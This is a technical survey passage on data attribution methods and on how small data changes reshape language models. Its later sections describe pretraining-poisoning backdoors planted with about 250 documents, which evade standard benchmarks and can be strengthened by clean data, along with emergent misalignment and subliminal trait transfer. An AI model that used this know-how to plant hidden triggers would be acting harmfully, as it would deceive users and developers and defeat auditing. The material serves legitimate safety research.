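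The next problem is the inverse of $H$. A large network has many directions in which the curvature is zero or nearly zero. Where it is zero, the inverse doesn't exist, and where it is nearly zero, the formula predicts enormous movements. Where the curvature is negative, the formula tracks a maximum along that direction, so it predicts movement opposite to that of gradient descent. The derivation also follows one minimum as it shifts, whereas retraining starts again from the initial weights and can end in a different basin. Finally, $H$ is too big to compute, since it has $10^{18}$ entries for a network with a billion weights.

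Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) reported that the estimates are unreliable for deep networks. Ilyas and Engstrom cite this work among the evidence that the best estimates for deep networks typically correlate only moderately with the results of retraining.

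Bae, Ng and colleagues gave part of the explanation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They found that the usual estimate answers a different question from retraining. The reason lies in how people make $H$ invertible. They replace it with an approximation $G$ that has no negative curvature, then add a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, which is known as damping. For a small change $\epsilon$ in the weight of example $i$, the resulting estimate is the movement $d$ that minimizes

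$$\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(\theta; z_i)\cdot d + \tfrac12\,d^\top (G + \lambda I)\,d.$$

A damped influence function describes a model that starts from its trained weights and adjusts to a change in how much the data counts, with a penalty for moving away from those weights. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, damping of 0.01 shrinks the movement about a hundredfold. The estimate may be useful for editing an existing model, but retraining from the initial weights involves no such penalty.

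### Fitting a predictor to retrained models

Ilyas, Park and colleagues avoided derivatives altogether in *Datamodels* (2022). Their method has three steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each.
2. Record the output of every model on the test example of interest.
3. Fit a linear function that predicts this output from the list of examples in the subset.

The fitted function, a datamodel, has one coefficient per training example. If each example enters a subset independently, the best coefficient for example $i$ is

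$$\mathbb{E}[f(w)\mid w_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(w)\mid w_i = 0],$$

the difference in average output between models trained with the example and models trained without it. Feldman and Zhang's influence estimates, described earlier, compare the same two groups of models. A datamodel therefore predicts the average counterfactual, and it doesn't require training to be smooth in the data weights. It does require the effects to be nearly additive, which is the limit that Saunshi and colleagues quantified.

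This method requires many training runs. With 50,000 examples there are 50,001 coefficients to fit, so an ordinary regression needs at least that many trained models. A penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero can reduce the number, but the method still requires far too many runs to be practical for a large language model.

### How researchers score a forecast

Researchers usually judge these methods by the linear datamodeling score. They remove a random set of examples, say 1% of the data, retrain the model, and record its output on each test example. After repeating this for many random sets, they compute the rank correlation between the actual and predicted outputs for each test example, then average the correlations. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Because only the ranking counts, a method whose predicted changes are all ten times too large can still score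 1.

The score also reflects how well a method estimates the effects of single examples. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) prove that, for two additive predictors, the ordinary correlation over random removals of a fixed size equals the correlation between their lists of per-example effects. If the true response is nearly additive, a high score therefore means that the estimated effects are mostly right across the training set.

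Estimates that correlate well with the true effects can still be badly wrong for a particular example. Suppose the true effects of 50,000 examples average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a method estimates all of them perfectly. If the dataset has one more example with a true effect of 20, which the method estimates as zero, the correlation is still 0.996, although the method has missed the most influential example.

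### Differentiating through a whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method MAGIC computes the influence function without assuming that training reaches a minimum. They first fix all randomness and make the training procedure smooth in the data weights. When Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through standard training procedures, the derivatives were often infinite.

Earlier sections described changes that make image classifiers smoother, such as widening the network. For the same purpose, in language models trained with Adam, Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant $\epsilon$ inside the square root by which Adam divides each update. The derivative of $1/\sqrt{v+\epsilon}$ with respect to $v$, the running average of a weight's squared gradients, has size $\tfrac12(v+\epsilon)^{-3/2}$. When $v = 10^{-12}$, adding $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the value they used for their largest model, reduces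 this size from $5\times10^{17}$ to $5\times10^{8}$.

With these preparations, the derivative follows from the chain rule. In plain SGD, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\sum_{i\in B_t} w_i\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t; z_i),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. Let $\Delta_t$ be the derivative of the final measurement with respect to the network's weights at step $t$. The calculation starts at the end of training with $\Delta_T = \nabla\phi(\theta_T)$ and works backwards. At each step it records a contribution for every example in the batch, then moves the derivative back by one step:

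$$\text{contribution of } i = -\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t; z_i)\cdot\Delta_{t+1}, \qquad \Delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}.$$

An example's influence is the sum of its contributions over all the steps that used it. For Adam, the calculation also has to track the running averages, since they affect later steps.

A run with one weight and two steps shows how this works. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss is again $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. The first step uses an example with $z = 1$ and moves the weight to 0.1. The second uses an example with $z = 3$ and moves it to 0.39. The measurement is the final weight, so the backward pass starts with a derivative of 1. The second example contributes $0.1\times(3-0.1) = 0.29$. Moving back one step multiplies the derivative by 0.9, so the first example contributes $0.1\times(1-0)\times0.9 = 0.09$.

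Ilyas and Engstrom then extrapolate along the tangent line by subtracting the influences of the removed examples from the actual output. They predict an output of $0.39 - 0.09 = 0.30$ without the first example and 0.10 without the second. Both predictions are exact, even though the weight is still far from any minimum after two steps. Because the two examples interact slightly, the prediction without either example is 0.01 instead of the true output of 0.

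The backward pass needs the state of the network at every step, in reverse order, and saving them all would take too much storage. Engstrom and colleagues save only some of the states and rerun short stretches of training to recover the rest. With $T$ steps and a chosen number $k$, this requires storing about $k\log_k T$ states and doing the equivalent of about $\log_k T$ extra training runs. For 1,024 steps and $k = 32$, that is about 64 saved states and two extra runs. The method works only if rerunning a step gives exactly the same result, which is another reason to fix the randomness.

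### Scores after random removals

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method on three training runs. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10; fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text; and trained Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to follow instructions. For Gemma-2B they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

When a random 1% of the data was removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on the classifier, while earlier methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, but the other methods' predictions were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same graph.

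The earlier methods were TRAK, which replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final weights, and EK-FAC, which uses the convex formula with a simplified estimate of the curvature. Neither follows the training run step by step, but the test itself may also account for part of their lower scores. Ilyas and Engstrom retrained with all randomness fixed, so the target was the single-run counterfactual. Even a perfect forecast of the average effect across runs would score poorly wherever the effect in that run differed from the average. A score of 0.25 therefore doesn't show how well these methods forecast averages.

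Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-9 and a language model of 92 million parameters, retraining 300 times for each removal size.

| Run | Source | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.96 | |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuning with LoRA | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.97 | |
| 92M model, fine-tuning on short stories | Chen and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.996 |

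Scores fall as more data is removed, because the true response becomes less linear. Ilyas and Engstrom saw this decline when removing up to 20% of the data. If $k$ random examples are removed, the additive part of the effect varies between subsets in proportion to $\sqrt k$, while the part due to interactions between pairs varies in proportion to $k$, assuming the interactions have no common direction. Removing five times as much data therefore makes the interactions about 2.2 times as important relative to the additive part. The fine-tuned story model shows no such decline at 5%, so its response must have been very close to linear. This fits with the earlier finding that fine-tuning is usually more stable than training from random weights.

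These results show that the effects of random removals are predictable in smooth training runs. Most of the runs Ilyas and Engstrom tested were fine-tuning runs, and they did not test deliberately chosen removals or the full pre-training of a language model.

### The start of training

Finding a smooth version of a training procedure can take a lot of work. Ilyas and Engstrom work around this by training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. This made the rest of the run smooth, which is consistent with the early period of high sensitivity that other researchers found by perturbing weights.

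The workaround does not fully account for the earliest data. If each batch holds 1,000 documents, 300 skipped steps cover 300,000 documents. In a single pass over the corpus, these documents never appear again, so they receive no score. With several passes, they receive scores only for their later appearances. The forecast is then for a model that saw the document early in training but not afterwards, whereas a deletion request requires a model that never saw it.

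Lee and colleagues tried to cover the entire pre-training run of a model with 86 million parameters and found the near-chance scores reported earlier. They also tried to limit the derivative by damping the optimizer more strongly, but the damped model solved none of 200 held-out arithmetic problems, compared with 189 for the reference model.

Short stretches of the same run were predictable. Most windows with 512 text blocks per step scored between 0.90 and 0.99, but a window of 400 steps scored $-0.08$. The number of steps and the batch size changed together in these tests, so either could explain the difference. A simpler method that only compares the gradients of the training block and the test problem at one checkpoint scored near zero on the windows where Lee and colleagues tried it. Following the updates therefore helps over short stretches, although it failed over the full run.

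### Asking many questions at once

Each MAGIC forecast predicts one measurement and takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC. But the compute those methods need hardly grows with the number of measurements, while MAGIC's grows in proportion. Scoring 500 test images separately with MAGIC would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs, which could be used to fit datamodels instead.

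A single backward pass is enough to predict how removing data would change the average loss on a benchmark, because $\phi$ can be that average. The method requires heavy computation only when a developer wants a separate answer for each test example.

Chen and colleagues greatly reduce this computation by mixing gradients. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from a weighted mix of 500 gradients returns the same mix of the 500 influence functions. They run 50 passes with different mixes and approximate each image's influence function by the best combination of the 50 results. Finding that combination also takes one forward pass of differentiation through training per mix. On CIFAR-10 with 1% removed, the score fell from 0.91 for the full calculation to 0.45 with 100 passes and 0.34 with 50.

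Their results also depend heavily on how a good estimate is defined. With 100 passes, one version of the method recovered the full table of influences with a relative error of 0.16, but its datamodeling score was 0.34. The version that scored 0.45 had a relative error of 0.78. The first version concentrates on test images whose loss is very sensitive to the data. If one image's influences are ten times as large as another's, ignoring the second image adds only about 1% to the squared error but ruins half of the forecasts.

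*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives a scheme that, after some precomputation, predicts what a model would output if any given subset of its training data had been left out. The scheme uses higher-order derivatives of the training process in random directions. For an error of $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, precomputation is slower than ordinary training by a factor of about $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring smaller logarithmic terms, and the scheme has to store about that many models. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ term is 100 for an error of 0.1 and 10,000 for an error of 0.01.

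Gunn's guarantee covers deep learning, but it depends on an explicit assumption called stability. Gunn argues that this assumption, unlike those of earlier work, appears fully compatible with training powerful AI systems. The supporting evidence so far is a minimal set of experiments with microgpt, a tiny language model, so it is still unknown whether the assumption holds for large networks.

### Disagreement between attribution methods

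For large language models, people mostly use methods that need less computation, and these often disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods fell into four families, which scored training documents by gradients, the model's internal states, the similarity of text embeddings from another model, or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately within a family and little between families.

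The comparison did not include retraining, so it cannot show which methods are right. Some disagreement is legitimate, because even exact effects give different rankings when the measurement or the change to the data differs. But a score based on shared words does not model training, and two methods that rank the same documents very differently cannot both accurately predict the results of the same retraining experiment.

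In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so it could have learned each fact only from the documents stating it. They then checked what share of those documents each method ranked at the top. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

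This test measures whether a method finds the right documents, which is different from predicting the result of retraining. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one may change almost nothing. A correct forecast would then give each a score near zero, so small errors could make the ranking unreliable.

Yu and colleagues did find an error that is easier to correct. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the gradients of the usual loss and of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are related by

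$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

When $p$ is 0.99, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient a hundredfold, so the words that state a fact the model has learned well contribute little to it. Using log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate benchmark that does involve retraining, switching to log-odds improved the results of all three methods tested by a factor of up to 4.9.

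### Removing the examples with the highest scores

Random removals are a weak test of a linear forecast that developers want to use for removing the particular examples behind a bad behaviour. Suppose the effects of 50,000 examples follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Removing 500 at random typically changes the output by about $22s$, because most of the effects cancel. Removing the 500 with the largest effects changes it by about $1{,}330s$ if the effects add up, so the forecast has to hold for a change about 60 times larger than in the random test.

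Even when a ranking is fairly good, the estimates for its top examples will overstate the effect of removing them, because selecting for high estimates also selects for errors that raise the estimate. If estimated and actual effects have a correlation of 0.25, the top 1% of examples by estimated effect average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean estimated effect, but only about 0.7 above the mean actual effect.

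Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested such interventions on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on the models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They then deleted the 2.5% of examples at one end of the ranking, or doubled their weight, and fine-tuned again in the same data order. The effects were unstable during training and sometimes went in the opposite direction from the prediction, and the modified runs showed no reliable advantage over the unmodified run. They also tried other weights and found no consistent relation between weight and effect.

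When Luo and colleagues instead rewrote the responses in the selected examples to decline or to answer, the models' behaviour shifted strongly in the intended direction, and more than when random examples were rewritten. The scores had located examples that matter for this behaviour, but they did not predict the effect of removing them. The cause could be EK-FAC's approximations, the size of the change, or the measurement, because the scores concern the probability of particular answers, while the test counted how often a model declined. This experiment does not show whether an exact derivative would have done better.

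Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, had more success with removal. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice, and the model began to behave badly in general. In every setting, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the bad behaviour. Their task was easier because a method only has to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. A simple filter, which measures how strongly each example activates an "evil" direction inside the model, often did about as well as influence functions and ran 20 times faster. The result supports using such scores to clean data, but the experiment did not test whether they predict how much the behaviour will change.

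Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment comes closest to comparing scores with the effect of removing a whole kind of data. The model solved 148 of 200 problems after random removals, but none without worked examples, although their average score was near zero. It solved 126 without simple arithmetic facts, 139 without code, and about 144 without verbal explanations. The more often a family's blocks appeared among the most extreme scores, the fewer problems the model solved without that family. Worked examples and arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Four families would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, so this is only a hint that the spread of the scores can indicate which data a model depends on when their sum does not.

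## Small amounts of data that change language models greatly

Lee and colleagues left out an eighth of the training text when they removed the worked examples. Other researchers have changed language models drastically with data that most people would call small. "Small" can mean that the examples are few, that they make up a tiny share of the training data, or that a reader would hardly notice how they differ from the ones they replace. Stability bounds depend only on the number of examples replaced and the size of the dataset, not on how similar the examples look.

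### A fixed number of planted documents

Attackers poison a training set by adding examples meant to change the model's behaviour. Often they want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean a very large number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough.

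They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much data. They used three seeds for every combination, for a total of 72 models.

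The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training, after the models had seen similar numbers of planted documents.

This result conflicts with the idea that uniform stability improves in proportion to the size of the dataset. Suppose a response to the trigger scores 0 if it is coherent and 1 if it is gibberish, and the 250 planted documents raise the average score from about 0 to about 1. The chaining bound $k\beta$ then requires $250\beta$ to be at least about 1, so $\beta$ must be at least about 0.004. If $\beta$ were $C/n$ for a constant $C$, the bound $250C/n$ would approach zero as the corpus grew, but the attack worked just as well on corpora more than 20 times as large.

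The largest corpora also trained the largest models, so $C$ might grow with model size. Two results count against this explanation. The 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models were equally vulnerable when they trained on half or twice as much data. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-answer pairs, some of which taught it to answer in German after a trigger. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 planted pairs. In the formula they fitted to these results, the number of planted pairs needed grows only like $\log\log n$.

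A $\beta$ of 0.004 could still be adequate for questions about a single document. The experiments rule out a $\beta$ that shrinks like $1/n$, but they do not show that any one planted document had a large effect. Once a backdoor is well established, removing one of 500 planted documents probably changes almost nothing. A method that scores documents by their individual effects could therefore miss all 500, as in the earlier example of 20 related documents.

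The attack worked under all three seeds, so the planted documents changed the average counterfactual as well as individual runs. The effect was also fairly predictable from the number of planted documents. Apart from the threshold between 100 and 250 documents, it is closer to the steep line $f_1$ than to the ripple $f_2$, and it does not look like the chaotic divergence between training runs described earlier.

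The usual tests of a model would not reveal such a change. Souly and colleagues planted a similar language-switching backdoor in Pythia 6.9B while continuing its training. The model's accuracy on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, raising the loss on those prompts by 10 raises the average loss by only 0.00001. Error stability and hypothesis stability at new examples can therefore hold despite a successful attack, since both average over ordinary inputs.

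Later training may remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on a small set of examples of correct behaviour, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that behaviour planted in 0.1% of the pre-training data survived clean post-training, while benchmark scores stayed the same. That is about 600 times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter run, so it is still unclear whether 250 documents would affect a finished assistant.

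### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Developers can also change a model's behaviour greatly without meaning to. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code, and the models began to behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues later found the same effect across several model families, sizes and training settings.

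Kowal and colleagues saw the bad behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B after one pass over the half-harmful datasets described earlier. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced it, and training on only those examples made it worse, so the harmful examples did not all contribute equally.

Whether this counts as a small change depends on what the learning algorithm $A$ includes. If $A$ is only the fine-tuning, half of its dataset is harmful, so a stability parameter of $C/n$ allows a change of up to $C/2$. The result is therefore consistent with even a modest $C$.

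If $A$ also includes pre-training, the fine-tuning examples are a tiny share of the data. Suppose that replacing 1,000 of them raises the chance of a harmful answer by 20 percentage points. Then $\beta$ is at least 0.0002, however many documents the pre-training corpus contains. Each fine-tuning example has more weight because fine-tuning sets are small, so using a single $n$ for the whole pipeline is misleading. Replacing a pre-training document and replacing a fine-tuning example need separate bounds.

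Emergent misalignment is a bigger problem for the informal assumption that data mainly affects behaviour on similar inputs. In Feldman and Zhang's image experiments, removing a memorized photograph mostly affected test photographs that looked like it. In emergent misalignment, training on code changes answers to questions unrelated to code. A developer who tested only the model's coding ability after fine-tuning would miss most of the damage.

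One possible explanation is that the model already represents something like a bad character, perhaps through the "evil" direction mentioned earlier. If many kinds of bad answer share such a direction, training on one kind could make the others more likely.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in similar ways on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. Misalignment varied across test questions, and the original model's activations on a question helped to predict how misaligned the answer would be after fine-tuning. Studying the original model might therefore give a developer some warning of which answers would change. None of the other learning schedules they tried produced a strong model that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better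 elsewhere.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, two datasets look interchangeable but produce models with different traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025. Nief and colleagues describe the basic experiment, which they largely followed:

1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
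3. Fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

Fine-tuning sometimes makes the student name cats far more often, although the fine-tuning data consists only of numbers. When the teacher favored wolves, one student, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers, up from 9% before fine-tuning.

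Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the common starting point of teacher and student. Let the student start with weights $\theta_0$ and give the teacher slightly different weights $\theta_0 + d$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the number prompts with respect to its weights. For small $d$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$. If the student minimizes half the squared difference between the outputs, its first gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ is

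$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^\top J d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step $\Delta\theta$ never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If a small gradient step $d$ gave the teacher a preference for cats, then moving partly along $d$ also increases the student's preference for cats. A student with different initial weights has different derivatives, so nothing guarantees the sign of $d\cdot\Delta\theta$.

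In the experiment, the teacher is given an instruction instead of new weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes work showing that such an instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. The signal is mostly in a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers. When researchers excluded these tokens from training, the transfer mostly disappeared.

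Researchers now disagree about whether a shared starting model is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because the link between a trait and particular numbers is essentially random and depends on the network. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when LoRA added an intermediate number of weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

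*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. It found transfer in base models, which have had no post-training, even when the teacher and student did not share initial weights, data order, training corpus, size or architecture. Transfer did not require LoRA either. In one of its settings, however, the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each token, which carry far more information than sampled numbers. Sharing initial weights may therefore matter most when the student gets less information from the teacher.

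The effect of the data also depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The model then mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers under that prompt, but in only about 1% under Qwen's usual prompt. Someone who tested it only with the usual prompt could easily conclude that the data had no effect.

The experiment refutes the assumption that datasets with the same apparent content produce the same model. It doesn't refute uniform stability, because it replaces the entire fine-tuning set. A person could not predict the difference by reading both sets of numbers. If the effect does depend on a shared start, training a small proxy model would not predict it either. Nief and colleagues also found that the random seed for generating the numbers mattered much more than the seed for training. Drawing a fresh dataset from the same teacher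 can therefore change the result, even when nobody has chosen the individual examples.

### Clean examples that strengthen a planted effect

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data hardly weakened their attacks. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data of the right kind can even strengthen a planted effect. In their simplest case, they trained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, all with a white patch in the corner and wrongly labelled 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

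The network then labelled 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when a patch was added to them. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4, without a patch, to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Images with no patch and no labelling errors could hardly have caused this error alone, so most of the effect comes from combining them with the rest of the training data.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Suppose the model predicts a trait as $3a + b$, where the task contributes $3a$ and the trigger contributes $b$. If the task and the trigger always appear together and the trait has the value 1, the smallest coefficients that fit are $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$. On a different task, the trigger then contributes only 0.1. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the trigger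 and have a trait value of 0, forces $a$ to 0 and $b$ to 1, so the trigger then accounts for the whole trait.

They found the same pattern in language models, including one that took on a 19th-century persona after fine-tuning. In most of these experiments, the clean examples closely resembled the planted ones, while unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. This may be why Souly and colleagues saw no strong increase or decrease.

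The influence of the planted images varies across datasets, so additive predictors miss this kind of interaction. An auditor who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could also wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

### A slightly larger share of one source

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, changed only the proportions of two sources. One was ordinary web text, and the other consisted of invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens and tested how many of these facts it could complete correctly. The averages over three seeds were:

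| Share of biographies in the training data | Facts completed correctly |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Guessing would score about 0.4%. A larger model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, scored near zero at a share of 30% but reached 80% at 40%. Training for longer did not compensate for a low share. At 20%, the smaller model learned almost nothing even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

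Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Suppose that a model can store $M$ bits and uses them wherever they lower the total loss most. If the biographies make up a share $r$ of the data and each fact accounts for a fraction $p$ of the biography text, storing one more bit about the facts lowers the loss by $rp$. If the loss on web text is $C_0 + A M^{-\alpha}$, one more bit there lowers the total loss by $(1-r)A\alpha M^{-\alpha-1}$. The model starts to learn the facts when the two gains are equal:

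$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{A\alpha}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

As the model stores facts, it has less capacity left for web text, so giving up each further bit worsens its predictions of web text more. If storing all the facts takes a tenth of the capacity and $\alpha$ is 0.283, the value Gu and colleagues estimated, then $r/(1-r)$ must rise by about 14% for the model to go from learning none of the facts to learning all of them. For example, $r$ would have to rise from 30% to about 33%.

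The same theory predicts that removing data can increase what a model knows. Gu and colleagues kept the share of biographies at 20% but used only some of the 1.28 million, so that each remaining one appeared more often:

| Biographies used | Facts completed correctly, out of all 1.28 million biographies |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

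Increasing the number of biographies from 720,000 to 800,000 eliminated almost everything the model learned about them. A derivative measured on the full set would give little indication of this, because removing a few biographies from that set changes almost nothing. These results are a strong argument against assuming that models vary smoothly with the data weights over large changes. They also show why small proxy models can be misleading, since a proxy below the threshold may learn nothing from a source that would help a larger model.

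The results on biographies and planted documents seem to conflict on whether share of the training data or number of appearances matters. Capacity probably explains part of the difference, because storing one association between a trigger and a behaviour takes much less capacity than storing facts about hundreds of thousands of people. Model size matters too. In experiments with biographies of varying frequency, Gu and colleagues found that the minimum frequency for learning a fact fell roughly as $M^{-1.15}$. Souly and colleagues increased the size of their corpora in proportion to model size, so under the same scaling the minimum number of appearances would fall as $M^{-0.15}$. That number would be nearly constant, falling by a factor of only about 1.6 from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

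This explanation is incomplete. For a model of fixed size, the capacity theory implies that the number of poisoned examples needed grows in proportion to the corpus, but Souly and colleagues found almost no such growth, even when they increased the fine-tuning data a hundredfold.

### Chosen and random changes

When $\beta = C/n$, the earlier bound says that replacing a share $q$ of the data causes a change of at most $Cq$. The smallest $C$ consistent with each experiment is therefore the observed change divided by the share replaced. For the biographies, the table below counts every appearance of a text as a separate example.

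| Experiment | Share replaced | Change in the measured rate | Smallest $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 planted documents, 600-million-parameter model | 0.0035% | about 1 | 29,000 |
| 250 planted documents, 13-billion-parameter model | 0.00016% | about 1 | 620,000 |
| 90 planted examples among 1,000 in fine-tuning | 9% | 0.8 | 9 |
| 90 planted examples among 100,000 in fine-tuning | 0.09% | 0.8 | 890 |
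| Biographies raised from 25% to 45%, 70-million-parameter model | 20% | 0.57 | 3 |
| Biographies raised from 30% to 40%, 410-million-parameter model | 10% | 0.8 | 8 |
| Numbers from a teacher that loves wolves | 100% of fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.4 |

Only the planted examples refute uniform stability of order $1/n$, because they require a $C$ that grows with the dataset. They also rule out parameter stability of that order, unless the loss becomes more sensitive to the weights as the dataset grows. The biographies require a $C$ of less than 10, so an effect can look sudden and still satisfy a $1/n$ bound.

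Defenders of stability can reply that the planted examples are a worst case. Random errors seem to have a much milder effect. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of language models, one on clean text and one on text with a share $\varepsilon$ of its tokens corrupted. They compared the models' perplexity, which rises with the loss, on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was close to a power law, $C\varepsilon^a$, with no sudden threshold.

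Halder and colleagues first show what a smooth theory would predict. Let $H$ be the curvature of the clean training loss at its minimum, and let $g$ be the difference between the average gradients on corrupted and clean data at that point. The corruption moves the weights by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$, which is the influence function applied to a whole class of data. If the loss on new clean text is also at its minimum there, with curvature $G$, it has no slope, and only a quadratic term remains:

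$$\text{increase in loss} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,g^\top H^{-1} G H^{-1} g.$$

Under this formula, reducing the share by a factor of ten reduces the harm by a factor of a hundred. The planted documents made up a share $\varepsilon = 0.0000016$ of the largest model's training data, so $\varepsilon^2$ is about $3\times10^{-12}$.

The language models did not follow the quadratic rule exactly. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it varied with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues obtain fractional exponents in a regression model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. In one regime, the exponent can be $1/2$, and $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is about 0.0013 for the same share. An exponent below 1 would violate any bound of the form $C\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. However, the corrupted labels in the regression model become more extreme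 as they become rarer, and the link between that model and language models is still a hypothesis.

The reply that these results are worst cases defends the average forms of stability, since a random replacement is almost never one of a coordinated set of planted documents. It does not help with examples that somebody selected, such as deletion requests, planted data and fine-tuning sets. Emergent misalignment does not require an attacker, only a developer who fine-tunes on a flawed dataset. For questions about selected examples, a guarantee has to cover every possible choice of examples. Developers can get such a guarantee only by changing how they train, for example by splitting the data among several models and combining their outputs by vote.

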